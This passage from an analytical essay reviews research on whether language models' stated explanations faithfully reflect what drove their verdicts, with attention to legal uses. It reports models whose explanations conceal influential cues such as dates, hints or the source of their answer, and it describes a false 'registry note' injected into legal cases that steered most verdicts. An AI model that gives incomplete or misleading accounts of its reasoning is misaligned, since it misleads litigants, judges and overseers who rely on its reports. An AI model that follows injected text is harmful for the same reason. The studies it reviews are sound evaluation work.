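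The *verdict shift rate* in their tables is the difference between how often a model picks the first text under the two arrangements. If it picks the first story in 80 of 100 pairs when that story has the 2025 label and in 50 when it has the 1950 label, the shift is 30 points. The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of explanations that mention the label. Across all models and labels, the average shift was about 18 points for forum answers and 23 for stories, while the average acknowledgment rates were 10% and 2%. The table gives four individual results, with the size of each shift but not its direction.

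| Model | Texts and label | Shift (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories, date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories, author's education | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Forum answers, date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Forum answers, author's ethnicity | 3 | 46% |

The averages are hard to compare because the acknowledgment rate covers every explanation, including those for verdicts that did not change. The result for Claude 3 Haiku shows more clearly that explanations can omit an influential cue, since the date strongly affected its choices and none of its explanations mentioned it. Explanations can also mention a cue that had little effect. In the last row, Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the label had almost no overall effect on its choices.

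### Do reasoning models disclose more?

Many newer models write a long *reasoning trace* before their final answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that such models mentioned cues more often than other models did, with large differences between types of cue. Still, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

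In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended their experiment to twelve open models and 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly academic. He used six kinds of hint, which all pointed to the same wrong option for a given question. One said that a Stanford professor believed that option was right, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

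The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it was an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. The low rate for the professor's opinion matters for law because legal files contain many opinions from experts, lawyers and lower courts.

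The rates also depend heavily on how researchers detect an acknowledgment. When Young used keywords first and a panel of three models for the unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) uses an even looser list of keywords, including "note that" and "observe", which are common in legal writing.

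Young also compared the reasoning traces with the final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Litigants would learn much less about the grounds for a decision if they saw only the final answer, and developers of closed models generally do not publish full traces.

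Researchers can also change the trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), inserting text into the models' reasoning reliably changed their outputs, so a trace can help cause an answer. Yet the models rarely mentioned the inserted text when explaining the change.

Asking a model directly which evidence mattered is not reliable either. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B several documents and asked which one, if removed, would change its answer the most. The researchers then removed each document in turn and found that the model had named the right one for only 26% of 200 questions. A judge who asks a model which exhibit decided a case may get an equally unreliable answer.

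One objection to tests like these is that they rest on a misunderstanding of how models explain themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate information about how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer, and a single run is weak evidence when answers vary at random. These are good reasons to repeat each test and to request an explanation in every version. An explanation that omits a cue can still mislead, because a reader may take it as a complete account.

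### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested models' stated reasons on legal material in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They required seven open models to name the authority behind each verdict, then kept the facts the same and changed the authority. For example, a model first decided whether a state had violated article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether it had violated article 3 on the same facts.

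The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers. Changing the authority altered 30.0% to 76.7% of verdicts in European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and 43.3% to 50.0% in a test on contracts. Rewording the article 8 question without changing the article altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it. They are right, because the models usually just repeated the authority from the question.

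It is less clear whether the models ignored the authority. The verdict should stay the same when the facts violate both articles or neither. In the contract test, the right answer changed in 12 of 30 cases, so a model that answered every case correctly would have changed its verdict 40% of the time, less often than the tested models did.

In those 12 cases, the verdict should always have changed, but it changed only 50.0% to 66.7% of the time. Ordinary mistakes could explain the shortfall. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on each version and its errors are independent. Its two verdicts will differ when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The models' accuracy on the contract test was between 57.7% and 76.7%, so they may have considered the authority and often applied it badly.

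In a fourth test, the researchers replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", which changed at most 21.7% of answers. This is weak evidence of a fault, because the surrounding text stayed the same and a case's name does not determine what the court held.

Sadhu and colleagues also added a false "registry note" to the article 8 cases, instructing the model to find a violation. Between 73.3% and 96.4% of the verdicts matched the note, but about half of the cases were in fact violations. Between 18.5% and 41.4% of the verdicts differed from those the same model gave without the note. This comes close to a hidden-cue test on legal cases, but the main results don't include how often the model's reasoning mentioned the note.

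### Checking an argument and predicting the next case

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to someone who checks it. A lawyer can look up the cited cases and decide whether the argument holds, as she would with an opposing brief. A clerk at the benefits office could catch the wrongful refusals by checking the filing dates. Such checking may be enough for those who think that only the justification matters. But people do not always check, and *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites evidence that readers rely too much on wrong explanations.

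Predicting the next case from the model's stated reasons is harder. Once the office changes its letters, the model refuses most claims that arrive on time, even though a refusal that cites the deadline suggests it would grant them.

Even a true reason can mislead if it is incomplete. Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim because it believes the claim was late and the claimant has too much capital, but its letter mentions only the deadline. The claimant proves that she filed on time, and the office refuses her again because of her capital.

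Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well explanations help predict a model's answers to similar questions. They gave a second model the first model's answer to one question and asked it to predict the answer to another, in which at most two features were different. The second model made this prediction with and without the first model's explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

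(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 30% of the possible improvement (0.09 / 0.30). Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, this figure was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Stated reasons therefore contain some information about a model's grounds. The questions were short and concerned health, business and ethics, so the benefit may be smaller for a long case file, which has many more details that an explanation could omit.

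Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose to let the car continue, explaining that it should not intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Nothing in the first explanation suggested that sex would affect the decision.
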